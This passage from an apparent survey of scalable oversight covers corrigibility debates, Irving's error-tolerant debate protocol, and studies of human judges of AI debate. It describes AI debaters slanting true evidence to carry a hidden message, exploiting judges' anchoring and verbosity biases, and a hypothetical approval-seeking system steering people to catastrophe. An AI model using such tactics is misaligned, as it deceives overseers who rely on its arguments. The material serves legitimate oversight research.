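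This could leave philosophy further behind. Companies may spend more on technical ability because customers pay for it. Dai also suspects that several alignment methods favour particular kinds of problem. He explains this with the polynomial hierarchy, a ranking of computational problems by difficulty. At the bottom are problems that a computer can solve quickly, and just above them are problems whose proposed solutions it can check quickly. If alignment methods mainly speed up work that resembles these lower levels, they may do little for philosophy, which could be much higher up or impossible to state in those terms.

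Shah replied that overseers don't have to solve this before they build a corrigible system, since the system could then help them. He also questioned whether AI would widen the gap. Humans are good at technology and only just capable of philosophy, so he thought philosophy might have more room for improvement, and a system could learn from the large amount of philosophy online. He expected systems developed in roughly the way humans were to have a similar mix of abilities.

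Dai pointed out that working out what makes philosophical reasoning good, which he calls metaphilosophy, is itself a philosophical problem, so a system that was poor at philosophy would be poor at this too. If it seemed to be helping, the overseers could not tell whether it was leading them towards the truth or away from it. He accepted that AI systems might develop philosophical ability anyway, since humans did and nobody understands how, but thought it risky to count on. Shah called that a strong argument for Dai's position. He remained optimistic, but admitted he had no good arguments for his optimism and took it out of his newsletter. One reason he offered was that over the past few centuries philosophical progress seems to have improved the world faster than technology has caused harmful upheavals. But he noted that people whose values had become corrupted along the way would also see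 this history as progress.

The argument's strength depends on whether people can recognise good philosophy that they couldn't have produced, as they can recognise a good backflip. If they can, an overseer with a good debate or a helpful system might train a system that is better at philosophy than the overseer. Neither Dai nor Shah had evidence on this. Experiments on how easily AI systems persuade human judges address part of this question, but they mostly use questions with known answers, which philosophy lacks.

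Christiano replied that if AI speeds up technology more than deliberation, that is a separate problem from alignment. Dai asked what would happen if the alignment method itself caused the imbalance. Researchers would then have to solve both problems together, unless they could offset the imbalance some other way. This seems right, but it gives no reason to think that amplification in particular causes the imbalance.

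Dai favours two technical approaches. One is to understand metaphilosophy well enough to build a system that can tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones. The other is to give the system a final goal set by idealised humans, for example simulated people in a safe and familiar virtual world. The system would learn from its real overseers only because they are the best available guide to what the idealised humans would say. If the real overseers became corrupted, a powerful enough system could stop relying on them and work out again what the idealised humans would say. A merely corrigible system has no such standard to go back to, and Dai thinks any corruption that occurred before a switch to this design would probably be permanent.

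It also matters whether overseers or users have to get the philosophy right. Shah hoped that most power would stay with the overseers, so that users with bad values could hurt themselves but not everyone else. Dai answered that this would give the overseers or their companies tremendous power, and that such power also corrupts people.

### The superintelligent messiah

Zhu describes in an essay how this might go wrong even if the system never disobeys anyone. He compares a corrigible system to a messiah, an extraordinarily wise and charismatic leader who sincerely wants to help. The messiah listens to criticism, is open about his plans, and helps his followers understand what they want. He never has to restrict them, because they want to follow him. But he might decide that they should all drink cyanide, and they might happily agree.

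Zhu doesn't expect a corrigible system to do anything that crude. In his main story, a team of researchers builds one just in time to prevent humanity from destroying itself. It tries to act only in ways its operators would approve of. It ends hunger and disease and lets people move into a virtual world, which 90% soon do. There they expand their intelligence, share their knowledge, and explore states of mind nobody has experienced before. A few years later, everyone in the virtual world has decided to spend eternity in blissful tranquillity.

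The last moral philosopher on Earth then asks the system to help wild animals that are suffering. It replies that this would take computing power away from the blissful, who would strongly disapprove of being disturbed, even to hear about the animals. The system admits that disturbing them would serve their values better, but it was built to seek their approval. It eventually gathers enough computing power to save the animals as well, but it also runs quintillions of simulations of tortured beings to learn how best to keep the humans happy. The system never takes control by force, and people endorse each step at the time.

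One commenter objected that the messiah's good intentions don't by themselves make him corrigible. Zhu had quoted Christiano's description of corrigibility but left out the words "help me", which show that the human stays in charge. A corrigible messiah who poisoned a few followers would stop when told to, and one who thought he was doing good would have no reason to hide the poison. The commenter agreed that operators could still give such a system a disastrous order. But the danger would then come from the operators and not the system, which he considered a substantial improvement. Developers could reduce the danger further by limiting the system's abilities or restricting it to a narrow field.

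Zhu restored the missing words and restated his claim more narrowly. He meant that a corrigible system might stay loyal and keep everyone alive, but that "the outcome can still be catastrophic" if its operators can't reason well about what matters. He was not claiming that the system would turn on them. The commenter accepted this version. Zhu acknowledged that he regards survival with an enormous waste of moral value as about as bad as extinction, and that this is probably an unusual view. He also withdrew his suggestion that the system would have an incentive to turn people into yes-men, and became more hopeful about limiting its abilities. Still, he found it hard to imagine a system that was superhuman at engineering or strategy and understood people well enough to be corrigible, but wasn't also superhumanly persuasive.

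Christiano asked why the people in the story decide so badly when they have had far more time to think than anyone alive today and are more intelligent and better informed. He also thought the same story could be told about a civilisation that became more powerful without ever building AI. He said that a system trained to choose actions people approve of when they see them has no reason to change what people will approve of later. He added that an attempt to do so would be the central case that corrigibility is meant to exclude.

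Zhu replied that a person could enthusiastically endorse each suggestion in a series and still end up almost anywhere, and he thought most of the possible outcomes were bad. He imagined an operator who becomes a suicide bomber this way. He said that if human reflection were robust, he would expect a system that seeks approval to lead to very good outcomes by default. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people who keep thinking will correct their mistakes, which an imagined case can't settle.

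A smaller case from the same discussion shows more directly how an overseer's beliefs could enter a system. A user asks an AI system to help them survive, and the system converts them to a religion because a church's support group would improve their chances. Whether this is manipulation or education depends on who is judging, since there is no objective test. An overseer who regards religious teaching as education will not train the system to avoid it. A member of that religion would be especially likely to see it that way, and would believe they were teaching the system to help. The commenter who raised the case preferred to call the result a failure of corrigibility. If that is the right name, even the honest, deferential behaviour that Christiano wants overseers to teach depends partly on their beliefs.

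### Which arguments apply to every overseer

The restricted-input dilemma applies to any human overseer, whatever their values. A wise and skilful overseer may lose more from the restriction than a mediocre one, because using their knowledge depends more on seeing the whole problem.

Dai also intends his argument about unfamiliar inputs to apply to everyone, though some people would cope for longer than others. A value commitment could make someone worse at judging new situations but also harder to talk into a new mistake, so the least committed overseer may not be the safest.

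The argument from philosophical difficulty applies to any overseer who can't reliably recognise good philosophy, which includes professional philosophers if Dai is right about the state of metaphilosophy. A religious or political commitment would add systematic error to already unreliable judgement.

Zhu's story of eternal bliss depends on ordinary people whose reflection isn't robust. The cyanide version depends on followers who have stopped questioning their leader, and the religious conversion depends on an overseer who mistakes manipulation for help. Selecting overseers carefully would help most in the last two cases.

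## The view that the procedure can tolerate unreliable overseers

If Dai is right, no amount of careful selection will produce an overseer without faults. Engineers often build dependable systems from parts that can fail, for example by fitting a spare pump or taking the same reading twice. Some researchers, several of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), want to treat the overseer in a similar way. They accept that some of the overseer's answers will be wrong and look for versions of amplification and debate that still reach the right result.

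### Random errors and shared ones

Suppose an amplified system splits a question into three parts, splits each part into three, and splits each of those into three again, producing 27 yes-or-no subquestions. The final answer is reliable only if all 27 are answered correctly. An overseer who gets each one wrong 2% of the time, at random, gets them all right with probability 0.98^27, or about 58%, so at least one answer is wrong in about 42% of cases.

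If five people answer each subquestion independently and the majority answer is used, that answer is wrong only when at least three of them are wrong, which happens about 0.008% of the time. Over 27 subquestions, the chance of any error falls to about 0.2%.

If the five people share one doctrine that causes all their errors, they are wrong on the same subquestions. The majority is then wrong as often as one person is, and 42% of trees still contain an error, however many people vote. Most groups probably fall between this case and fully independent errors. If half of each person's errors came from the doctrine and half from lapses of attention, voting would correct nearly all the lapses and still leave an error in about 24% of trees.

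These figures assume that errors are spread evenly, but errors from a doctrine tend to cluster in particular subjects. A religious overseer who is wrong on 2% of all subquestions may be perfectly reliable about taxation but wrong every time an answer depends on the age of a rock. A government asking that kind of question could not rely on the low average.

### Errors in unknown places

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a way for debate to tolerate some errors of this kind. Geoffrey Irving, who was the lead author of the 2018 debate paper and now works at AISI, describes the human as a function H: X → ΔY, where X is the set of questions and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over the set of answers, Y. The function returns a distribution because the same person may answer a question differently on different days.

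In mathematical models of debate, a procedure, M, consults a human. M could be an amplification tree in which people answer the questions at the tips of the branches. Running all of M would take far too much human time, so two AI systems debate what it would conclude, and the judge checks only a small part. The models assume that M would give a safe answer if someone ran it in full with real people, so M has to cope with every kind of human error. It can deal with random errors by asking again, but for systematic errors it has to find different questions that avoid the subject on which people are wrong.

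Irving thinks this is a lot to ask. He would rather start with a debate procedure that is safe only if people make no errors, or only random ones, and change it to tolerate a limited number of systematic errors. He assumes H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from a distribution μ. The designers don't need to know which questions these are, but if they do know, they can try something simpler, such as not asking the religious overseer about old rocks.

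The new debate has an unusual rule:

1. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob argues that it is false.
2. Bob chooses a classifier R, which marks some of the questions that the human might have to answer.
3. R may mark no more than a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ.
4. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob may replace the human's answer with any answer he likes.

Letting Bob replace some of the human's answers guards against the human's mistakes, even though it also lets him falsify evidence. Suppose Alice's statement is false and her case relies on those mistakes. They affect at most a fraction ε of the questions, so Bob can mark exactly those questions and put in the right answers, and her case fails. The designers don't have to find the mistakes themselves, because Bob has a strong incentive to do so.

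If Alice's statement is true, Bob will mark the answers she most needs and replace them with false ones. She can still win if she has another argument for her conclusion that doesn't rely on those answers. According to Irving, if both have unlimited ability, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that is robust to an ε-fraction of errors. The drawback of this protection is that she will sometimes lose when she is right.

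In the repository case, suppose Alice argues that the site is unsafe. If her only evidence of fast-moving water is the third borehole, Bob can overwrite the judge's answer about that borehole and win. She would need other evidence, such as traces of recent rainwater deep in the rock. It might be better to make Alice argue that the site is safe. If the site were safe but the evidence for it was thin, she would lose and the government would keep looking, which is a much less dangerous mistake than burying waste in the wrong place.

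R would be far too large to write out, since it has to classify every possible question. Irving instead suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, after Bob has seen the main question but before the debate begins. The designers can ask Cliff whether he would reject a particular query, and they reset him each time so that he can't adapt to earlier ones. They also test him on queries drawn from μ to check that he doesn't reject too many.

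Cliff may have to work out a great deal about a debate before it happens. Irving considers building him up gradually as the debate proceeds, but doesn't know how to do this when different branches can lead to the same query. He is also less sure what happens when Alice and Bob have limited abilities, because the protocol can then guard only against sets of errors that they can describe efficiently. A doctrine might therefore be easier to handle than an assortment of unrelated misconceptions, since a short description such as "anything that depends on the Earth being more than 6,000 years old" covers many errors.

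### Ordinary questions and the questions debaters choose

The limit ε means little until someone specifies the distribution μ. It could be a natural distribution, such as the mix of questions people normally get, or the induced distribution, the mix that reaches the judge once the debaters have learned to play well.

An overseer who is wrong on 1% of ordinary questions will be wrong 30% of the time if the debaters draw 30% of their queries from that 1%. In a tree of 27 subquestions, that is about eight wrong answers. This can happen without anyone planning it, because training rewards debaters for winning. If a debater happens to win by bringing up the age of rocks in front of the religious overseer, it will learn to bring it up more often.

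The overseer is wrong on only 1% of ordinary questions, but this doesn't make the debate safe, because the overseer is wrong more often on the debaters' questions. The designers could raise ε to 30%, but Bob could then overwrite so many answers that Alice would have few arguments left. An error rate measured in an experiment likewise applies only to the mix of questions in that experiment.

The designers can easily find the induced distribution by observing what the trained debaters do, but they may not know the natural distribution. In either case, as Irving points out, the limit on human error is still an assumption.

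### How much error to allow for

In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai asked how anyone would choose ε. Irving wanted assumptions about people that experiments can verify, but many important questions have no known right answers against which to check people's answers.

Dai also gave an analogy with a pessimistic conclusion, though he wasn't sure how relevant it was. In it, the human is replaced by a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given computer program will eventually stop or run forever, which no ordinary program can do in every case. Alice and Bob debate whether one particular program stops, and μ gives every program equal weight. The oracle's answers about programs relevant to this one are a tiny fraction of the total, so Bob can overwrite all of them. Even though the oracle is never wrong, Alice then has a very hard time making her case unless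 she can prove it without the oracle.

Something similar could happen in the repository case. Questions about a single rock formation make up far less than 1% of the questions people ask, so Bob could overwrite every answer about the site, including the ones about rainwater. Extra evidence from the same site would then no longer help Alice. If the designers restricted μ to questions about the site, Bob could overwrite only a few of those answers. But the overseer would then have to be right about nearly everything at the site, and that is the subject on which the party member's commitment does the most damage.

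Dai's analogy assumes that Bob chooses his classifier after seeing the main question, as he does in the version with Cliff. If Bob had to choose beforehand, he couldn't target the evidence for a particular claim. He would have to find the human's errors on every subject, which seems much harder.

Irving's reply addressed the choice of ε but not the halting analogy. He said designers could sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for example on larger teams with more expertise and time. Comparing those answers with the usual ones would give some idea of ε if the designers also knew μ, which he admits is hard. This would probably detect ordinary ignorance, but it would miss a commitment that the larger team shared, so someone would have to choose a team that didn't share it.

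His other suggestion was that the designers raise ε until the system stopped making progress on a useful task, such as AI safety research, and then lower it a little. He says this "isn't amazing" but expects to need similar methods for other safety settings. It gives as much protection as the designers can get while keeping the system useful, but it gives no reason to think that the overseer's real error rate is below the limit.

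Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, wanted a much more detailed theory of human error. People make more mistakes when they are ill, tired, rushed or stressed, and some of these mistakes are mostly random, while manipulation produces mistakes in a predictable direction. He suggested that AI systems should study these patterns, which would require a system already close enough to aligned to do the research well. This resembles Christiano's basin of attraction, and people would still have to check that the system starts inside the basin.

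### Weak checks and badly executed checks

A single error rate doesn't show whether the fault lies in the check or in the person doing it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* separates the two in a simpler setting, where one person questions one AI system and decides whether to accept its claim. Let q be an upper limit on the chance that a check passes a false claim when the person carries it out correctly. Let c be a lower limit on the chance that the person does carry it out correctly. In the worst case, a badly executed check always passes, so the chance that a false claim passes one round is at most

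1 − c(1 − q).

The smaller this number is, the more evidence a passed check provides. The person accepts the claim when the accumulated evidence reaches a fixed threshold, and rejects it if any check fails. The chance of ever accepting a false claim then stays within a chosen limit, no matter how the AI system adapts its answers.

More checks make false claims less likely to get through, but they also give true claims more chances to fail. In one example, a reviewer checks the product of two matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying them directly is an exact check, but the reviewer is assumed to do it correctly only 93.8% of the time. The chance of accepting a wrong product could therefore be as high as 6.2%, above the target of 5%.

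For the same effort, the reviewer could run five quick randomised tests, each of which misses a wrong product at most half the time. The reviewer carries out each test correctly about 99% of the time, so the chance of accepting a wrong product falls to at most 3.3%, while a correct product still passes at least 91% of the time. Ten such tests would lower the maximum chance of accepting a wrong product to about 0.1%, but they would also lower the minimum chance of passing a correct one to 83%, even if the reviewer stayed just as careful.

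The advantage of the smaller tests depends on the assumed numbers. If direct multiplication were half as demanding, it would meet both targets too. The study's simulations used AI systems rather than people on both sides, so they don't show what values of c are realistic.

The result doesn't require errors in different rounds to be independent, but c has to hold in every round whatever happened earlier, including unnoticed mistakes. Occasional lapses of attention might satisfy this condition, but the engineer's attachment to her report probably wouldn't. If she is almost certain to misjudge any check that threatens the report, c is close to zero and the formula gives a number close to one, so even many passed checks provide almost no assurance.

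It is also hard to find q for many of the questions in the repository case. For a matrix product, the mathematics guarantees that a random test has a certain chance of catching an error. No such guarantee exists for deciding whether a laboratory's methods are sound. The model also leaves out statements with no definite truth value, which may include statements about how much exposure is acceptable.

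### Allowing for what the evaluator believes

A mistaken approval can still be informative if the AI's designers know what the evaluator thought the AI had done. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) discusses an early experiment in which an AI system had to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. Evaluators watched a video and sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it. Their approval rewarded the wrong behaviour. If the designers had known what the evaluators believed, they could have treated the approval as a reward for grasping.

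Lang and Forré describe behaviour by its features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball and how gently it moved. The overseer gives each feature a value, and the true worth of the behaviour is the sum of these values, weighted by how strongly each feature is present. The overseer's feedback uses the same values but weights them by how strongly the overseer believes each feature is present. If the designers know these beliefs, they can infer the values from the feedback and apply them to what really happened.

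Suppose an evaluator gives 12 points to a video that seems to show a gentle grasp and 2 points to one that seems to show a gentle miss. The grasp must be worth 10 points and the gentleness 2. If every video seemed to show a gentle grasp, the designers would know only that the grasp and the gentleness were worth 12 together. Lang and Forré show that this ambiguity disappears when the evaluator's beliefs vary enough to cover the possible combinations of features.

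Nobody can list all the features a person cares about, so the paper also allows a broader model that can represent every set of values and feedback the true model could. It suggests building this broader model from a large AI model. The proposal is theoretical and leaves experiments to later work.

The approach suits the religious overseer quite well. From ordinary training, the system might learn that this overseer dislikes the site. With a model of the overseer's beliefs, the designers would see that the overseer expected more than 160 fault movements. The system would then learn from the rejection that 160 movements are too many, a sensible standard that it could apply to the true figure.

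The party member is harder to model. He may approve the site because he believes the water takes 250,000 years to reach the surface, or because he wants the site to pass. His approval doesn't show which, and he may not know himself. The related proposal *Can we trust the judge?* would model debate judges using signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. That might at least show whether he demands more evidence for bad news than for good.

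### Correct verdicts from slanted evidence

A debate can lead the judge to the right verdict and still mislead them about something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of two systems debating whether a bridge is unsafe. One of them can prove that it is unsafe using true evidence selected to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge then gets the right answer about safety but a slanted view of the cause, which the systems did not debate.

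Their mathematical model uses a version of debate in which one system makes a series of probability estimates and an opponent can challenge any that look wrong. The estimates come from samples, so the opponent has to allow a small margin for honest error. A debater can shift each estimate within that margin, in a direction that depends on the hidden message. This barely changes its chance of winning, but information about the message builds up over the rounds.

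Holland and colleagues suggest also letting the opponent challenge the average error over a run of recent rounds. Honest errors tend to cancel out, so a constant slant is easier to detect in the average. Averaging over 100 rounds makes it possible to detect a slant about a tenth as large as before. In their model, an honest debater defending a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while one with a slant large enough to detect wins less than 1% of the time. The remedy gives the judge more work and covers only this way of slanting the evidence.

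The model measures how much information the transcript contains, but doesn't show whether a human judge would notice or believe it. If people pick up such hints, a debate could correctly reject the repository site but leave the party member convinced that a rival party had tampered with the boreholes. He would then bring that belief to the next question he judged.

### What people can supervise

These proposals treat human error as something designers can limit or correct. In 2026, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, argued that researchers know surprisingly little about the human judgements that alignment training depends on. They want research on five bottlenecks:

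- People's judgements are biased and shift with the context.
- People hold different values and disagree about them.
- They can pay attention to only so much, and review only so much in a given time.
- They find it hard to work out what would have happened otherwise.
- They can't reliably check work that goes beyond their own expertise.

Limited attention fits the tolerance models fairly well, since it mainly makes people less likely to carry out a check correctly. The problem may still get worse. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes the human as fast becoming the weak link, because AI systems produce longer and more complex work and people judge it under time pressure. Context-sensitive judgement fits Irving's model less well. If someone's answer depends on how a question comes up, the context has to be part of the question, and the debaters control much of that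 context.

Contested values are even harder to handle. If two people disagree about how much radiation future residents should be allowed to receive, and neither is mistaken, it makes no sense to limit the fraction of wrong answers. The research agenda on AISI's *Cognitive Science* page avoids this problem by assuming that each output has a true quality that someone could in theory know.

That agenda suggests several experiments, including weighting people's ratings by their confidence. This should help if people are less sure when they are wrong, but a committed overseer may be most confident about the questions on which the commitment misleads them. Scalable oversight also depends on small changes in the input not producing large changes in the result, which AISI wants to test with human participants.

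### Evidence that shares a fault

The independence of errors matters when people combine evidence about whether an AI system is safe, as it did in the tree of 27 subquestions. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan to have AI agents do the research needed to align their successors. This research would produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next system is not pursuing a hidden objective. The paper argues that the assessment could look convincing and be badly wrong even if none of the agents were trying to sabotage the work.

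The reason is that much of this research consists of "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear standard of success and which humans judge in systematically flawed ways. One such task is deciding what a test of honesty implies about a system's behaviour in the real world. Physicists once widely accepted that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until later experiments and theory corrected them. Developers may not get the chance to correct their mistakes, because releasing a dangerous system could be catastrophic before anyone noticed the error.

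In one example from Bowkis and colleagues, an AI agent writes ten papers, each giving evidence that its successor is safe. Suppose each paper has a 30% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous system. If the papers fail independently, the chance that all ten do so is about six in a million. But suppose they all rely on one theory of how AI agents behave, which has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that papers based on a wrong theory always clear the system. Then the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 10%. These percentages are invented, but Bowkis and colleagues warn of the same kind of overconfidence.

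Errors can be shared because the agents have the same training, the human reviewers have the same biases, and the research relies on the same assumptions and methods. Some of these connections are easy to see, as when two papers use the same technique, but others may involve a group of papers without showing up in any pair. Training also makes the errors harder to catch, because an agent that learns from human approval will tend to keep the errors its reviewers miss. This is another way for mistakes to collect in the part of μ where people are wrong.

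Bowkis and colleagues see two reasons why amplification and debate don't yet solve this. First, some of the subquestions will still need difficult judgements, on which experts disagree, although splitting up the question helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole. Second, the answers have to be combined. Debate usually breaks a claim into steps of a deductive argument, which are simple to combine, but a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on one another in complicated ways, and existing methods can't do this satisfactorily.

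The repository case has the same difficulty. If the engineer trained a system and the government asked ten copies of it for separate reports, all ten might estimate that the canisters would last 150,000 years, and their agreement would be little better evidence than her original answer. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing new methods on tasks that experts can judge but other people can't. Non-experts would combine evidence that contains complicated shared errors, and the researchers could compare the results with the experts' answers.

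## Whether judges with limited knowledge and ordinary biases reach true answers

The three views first differ on whether help from AI makes up for a weak judge, which researchers have tested with people since 2022. The first experiments used QuALITY, a set of hard reading-comprehension questions about long texts, and one or two rounds of debate did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. In 2023 Michael and colleagues let the debaters read a text that the judge couldn't see, and judges were then more accurate with debate than with consultancy. A 2024 study led by Akbir Khan got similar results with AI debaters, and its judges were even more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. But debaters in these experiments could win by quoting the hidden text, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can read it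 too. Another 2024 study, led by Zachary Kenton of Google DeepMind, used AI judges. When nothing was hidden from them, they were not reliably more accurate with debate than when they answered directly.

Newer experiments use much stronger AI models and more often let the judge see all the evidence. Some let the consultant choose which answer to defend, and some train the debaters to win instead of just asking them to argue. Researchers have also begun to record what judges believe beforehand, as *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) did for claims about COVID-19.

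### Making up for missing knowledge

One early result suggested that people could supervise a more knowledgeable system just by talking to it. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues gave people hard multiple-choice questions and an imperfect chatbot to consult. People who consulted the chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone, on both QuALITY and MMLU, a test of factual knowledge.

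Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed that data in *Confirmation Bias* and suggest a less encouraging explanation. Many participants may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and accepted the chatbot's answer when they didn't. According to an earlier version of the paper, released in 2025, participants who answered the factual questions correctly had sent the chatbot an average of 4.5 messages, and those who answered wrongly had sent 5.6. In a replication the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If cross-examination was exposing the chatbot's mistakes, the longer conversations should have produced more correct answers.

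A person who answers the questions they know and accepts a chatbot's answers to the rest can score higher than either would alone, without evaluating any arguments. Suppose the chatbot gets 75% of questions right, and the person knows the answers to 20% of the questions it gets right and 20% of those it gets wrong. Together they score 20% + 0.75 × 80% = 80%. If the chatbot is right 99% of the time, they score 99.2%, so the person adds only 0.2 percentage points.

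The message counts are only suggestive, because people may also talk longer about questions they find hard. The pattern did not appear on QuALITY, where people may have contributed reading skills that the chatbot lacked.

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment on subjects most people know little about: contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each of the 192 participants answered four two-option questions, discussed them with GPT-3.5, and answered again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. It was right on three of the four questions. Half the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both options, which amounts to a single round of debate.

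Talking to the model raised participants' accuracy from about 55% to 71%, but always accepting the model's own answer would have scored 75%. Participants who read both arguments scored 73% and the others scored 69%, a difference that was not significant. The arguments seemed to help on the questions the model got wrong, where an overseer is most needed, but this comes from an exploratory analysis.

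In 72 conversations, participants reached the right answer even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they had noticed contradictions in the model's responses, worked out the answer from information in those responses, or both. In another 20, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. Recchia and colleagues doubt that looking for contradictions would work against a competent liar or a system that was consistently mistaken.

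Their second experiment gave people far more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions at $17.50 each. For each question, they read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of the freelancers also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference. The lists may have been poor, since experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to steer a non-expert in a useful direction.

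Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. Their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 and 6 in the two assisted groups. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 assisted participants, and two others scored 50% and 58%. This group wasn't randomly assigned, and ten people are too few for a firm conclusion. Still, deference to GPT-4's answers would produce this pattern, because it would raise the scores of the weakest participants and lower those of the strongest.

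Recchia and colleagues also cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covered 106 experiments on people working with AI. People and AI together usually did better than either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI. When the AI was better, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant for, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone.

These results are evidence against the idea that good intentions and a helpful chatbot are enough, at least on questions of fact. They are weaker evidence about amplification or full debate. In the published paper, Recchia and colleagues say that their null results apply only to the simple procedures they tested and provide little evidence about how promising scalable oversight is in general.

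### When a critic helps a weak judge

A debate also gives the judge a critic who benefits from finding mistakes. Earlier studies found that AI-written criticism helps people notice flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invent problems. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examines when such criticism is useful, using weaker AI models in place of human judges.

In these experiments, a stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. The same model also acted as a critic, which agreed or disagreed with the solution. The judge could see the whole problem and had to decide whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer argued for its own solution and there was no critic.

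The researchers tried five pairs of debater and judge. In three of them, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. These judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. Accepting fewer wrong solutions is the more useful improvement for training, because a system whose flawed work is approved learns to produce more of it. The critic made no difference in the other two pairs.

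The critic helped when it was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what it said. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, judges often worked through the problem themselves when they had no critic. With a critic, they did so less, and tended to summarise its objection and treat it as testimony. For one judge, the share of correct verdicts that included its own checking fell from 67–82% to 16–31%. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiments don't show which matters more, and five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

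Rebuttals added almost nothing. A single criticism did about as much good as a full exchange.

If people behave in the same way, a critic will help most when it makes the dispute easy to check. For example, a judge can test the claim that a program fails on a particular input by running the program. But if the critic says that a laboratory prepared its metal samples badly, the judge may have to take one side's word for it, and in that case the critic only adds a second expert to defer to.

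### Confidence in a wrong answer

So far the judges' main problem has been a lack of knowledge. Recchia and colleagues also found signs of confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports existing beliefs. After 20 minutes of research, the freelancers in their second experiment became more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. The same happened in a later group who could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer.

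Recchia and colleagues think that participants may have become more confident whenever they confirmed any part of the answer. In the repository case, an overseer who reads that the canisters will last 150,000 years might look up the metal, find that the system has described it accurately, and become more certain of the lifetime, even though nobody disputed the description of the metal.

This bias is hard to separate from ignorance. GPT-4 was usually right, so participants had good reason to trust it at first, and a beginner in contract law might not recognise a page that refutes the answer. Participants also had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, since their confidence moved more towards the right ones. A better test would compare people who see the answer before researching with people who see it afterwards. The closest available comparison is with the ten people who worked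 alone, and on average they did no better.

Recchia and colleagues suspect that the same thing could happen without an explicit consultant. Someone who has to decide whether a powerful system is aligned will already know that it claims to be. They will probably have seen it do well at other things, and their employer may be hoping for a favourable verdict, so they won't be neutral when the debate starts.

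### Arguments aimed at the judge's biases

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a debater can exploit judges' ordinary biases when an opponent can object. The debates were about detective stories with known solutions. One AI debater accused the real culprit, the other accused an innocent suspect, and neither could make up facts. Each of 369 participants read one debate and decided who was guilty.

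There were 68 debates, based on four stories. In 64 of them, one side used a style aimed at one of four biases:

- anchoring, which is giving too much weight to what one hears first
- overlooking logical fallacies
- trusting technical or professional-sounding language
- preferring longer answers, or verbosity bias

Sometimes the side accusing the culprit used the style and sometimes the other side did, so the researchers could separate the effect of the style from the effect of being right.

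On average, the styles shifted judgements by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). In an evenly matched case, a debater would win about 58.6% of the time when using the style and 41.4% when the opponent used it. The estimates for individual styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that such styles work on average, but it doesn't show which of them do.

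An effect of this size matters more when many judges vote, because they all lean the same way. If the liar uses the style in a case that would otherwise be even, and each of 25 judges independently sides with the liar 58.6% of the time, the majority will side with the liar in about 81% of such cases.

The 8.6 points probably overstate the general effect of these styles, because Liu and colleagues selected the debates. They had six AI models judge each debate, and accepted it only if the style moved at least one model towards the side using it and moved none the other way. They rewrote the debates that failed this test until they passed. But training a debater to win is also a form of selection, with many more attempts and a reward for each success, so the selected debates may be more realistic than unselected ones.

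Speaking order also seems to have mattered. Participants chose correctly 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, but only 41% when it spoke second. They therefore agreed with the first speaker 63% of the time when that speaker was right and 59% when that speaker was wrong. Overall, they were right only slightly more than half the time. The particular suspects may explain some of this, because there were only four stories and the order never changed within a story. The researchers had chosen the innocent suspect whom earlier readers most often blamed.

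Liu and colleagues didn't test people who read the stories alone, so their results don't show that debate is worse than no debate. A debate can inform people and still leave them open to manipulation. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, for example, single judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it.

The style also helps whichever side uses it. If both debaters learned it, the advantages might cancel out, though the experiment didn't test this. They would not cancel out if the honest debater avoided such styles on principle, or if developers trained it to argue plainly. Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie would then hold only if the advantage of arguing for the truth were large enough to outweigh the advantage of the style.

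### Persuasion with and without an opponent

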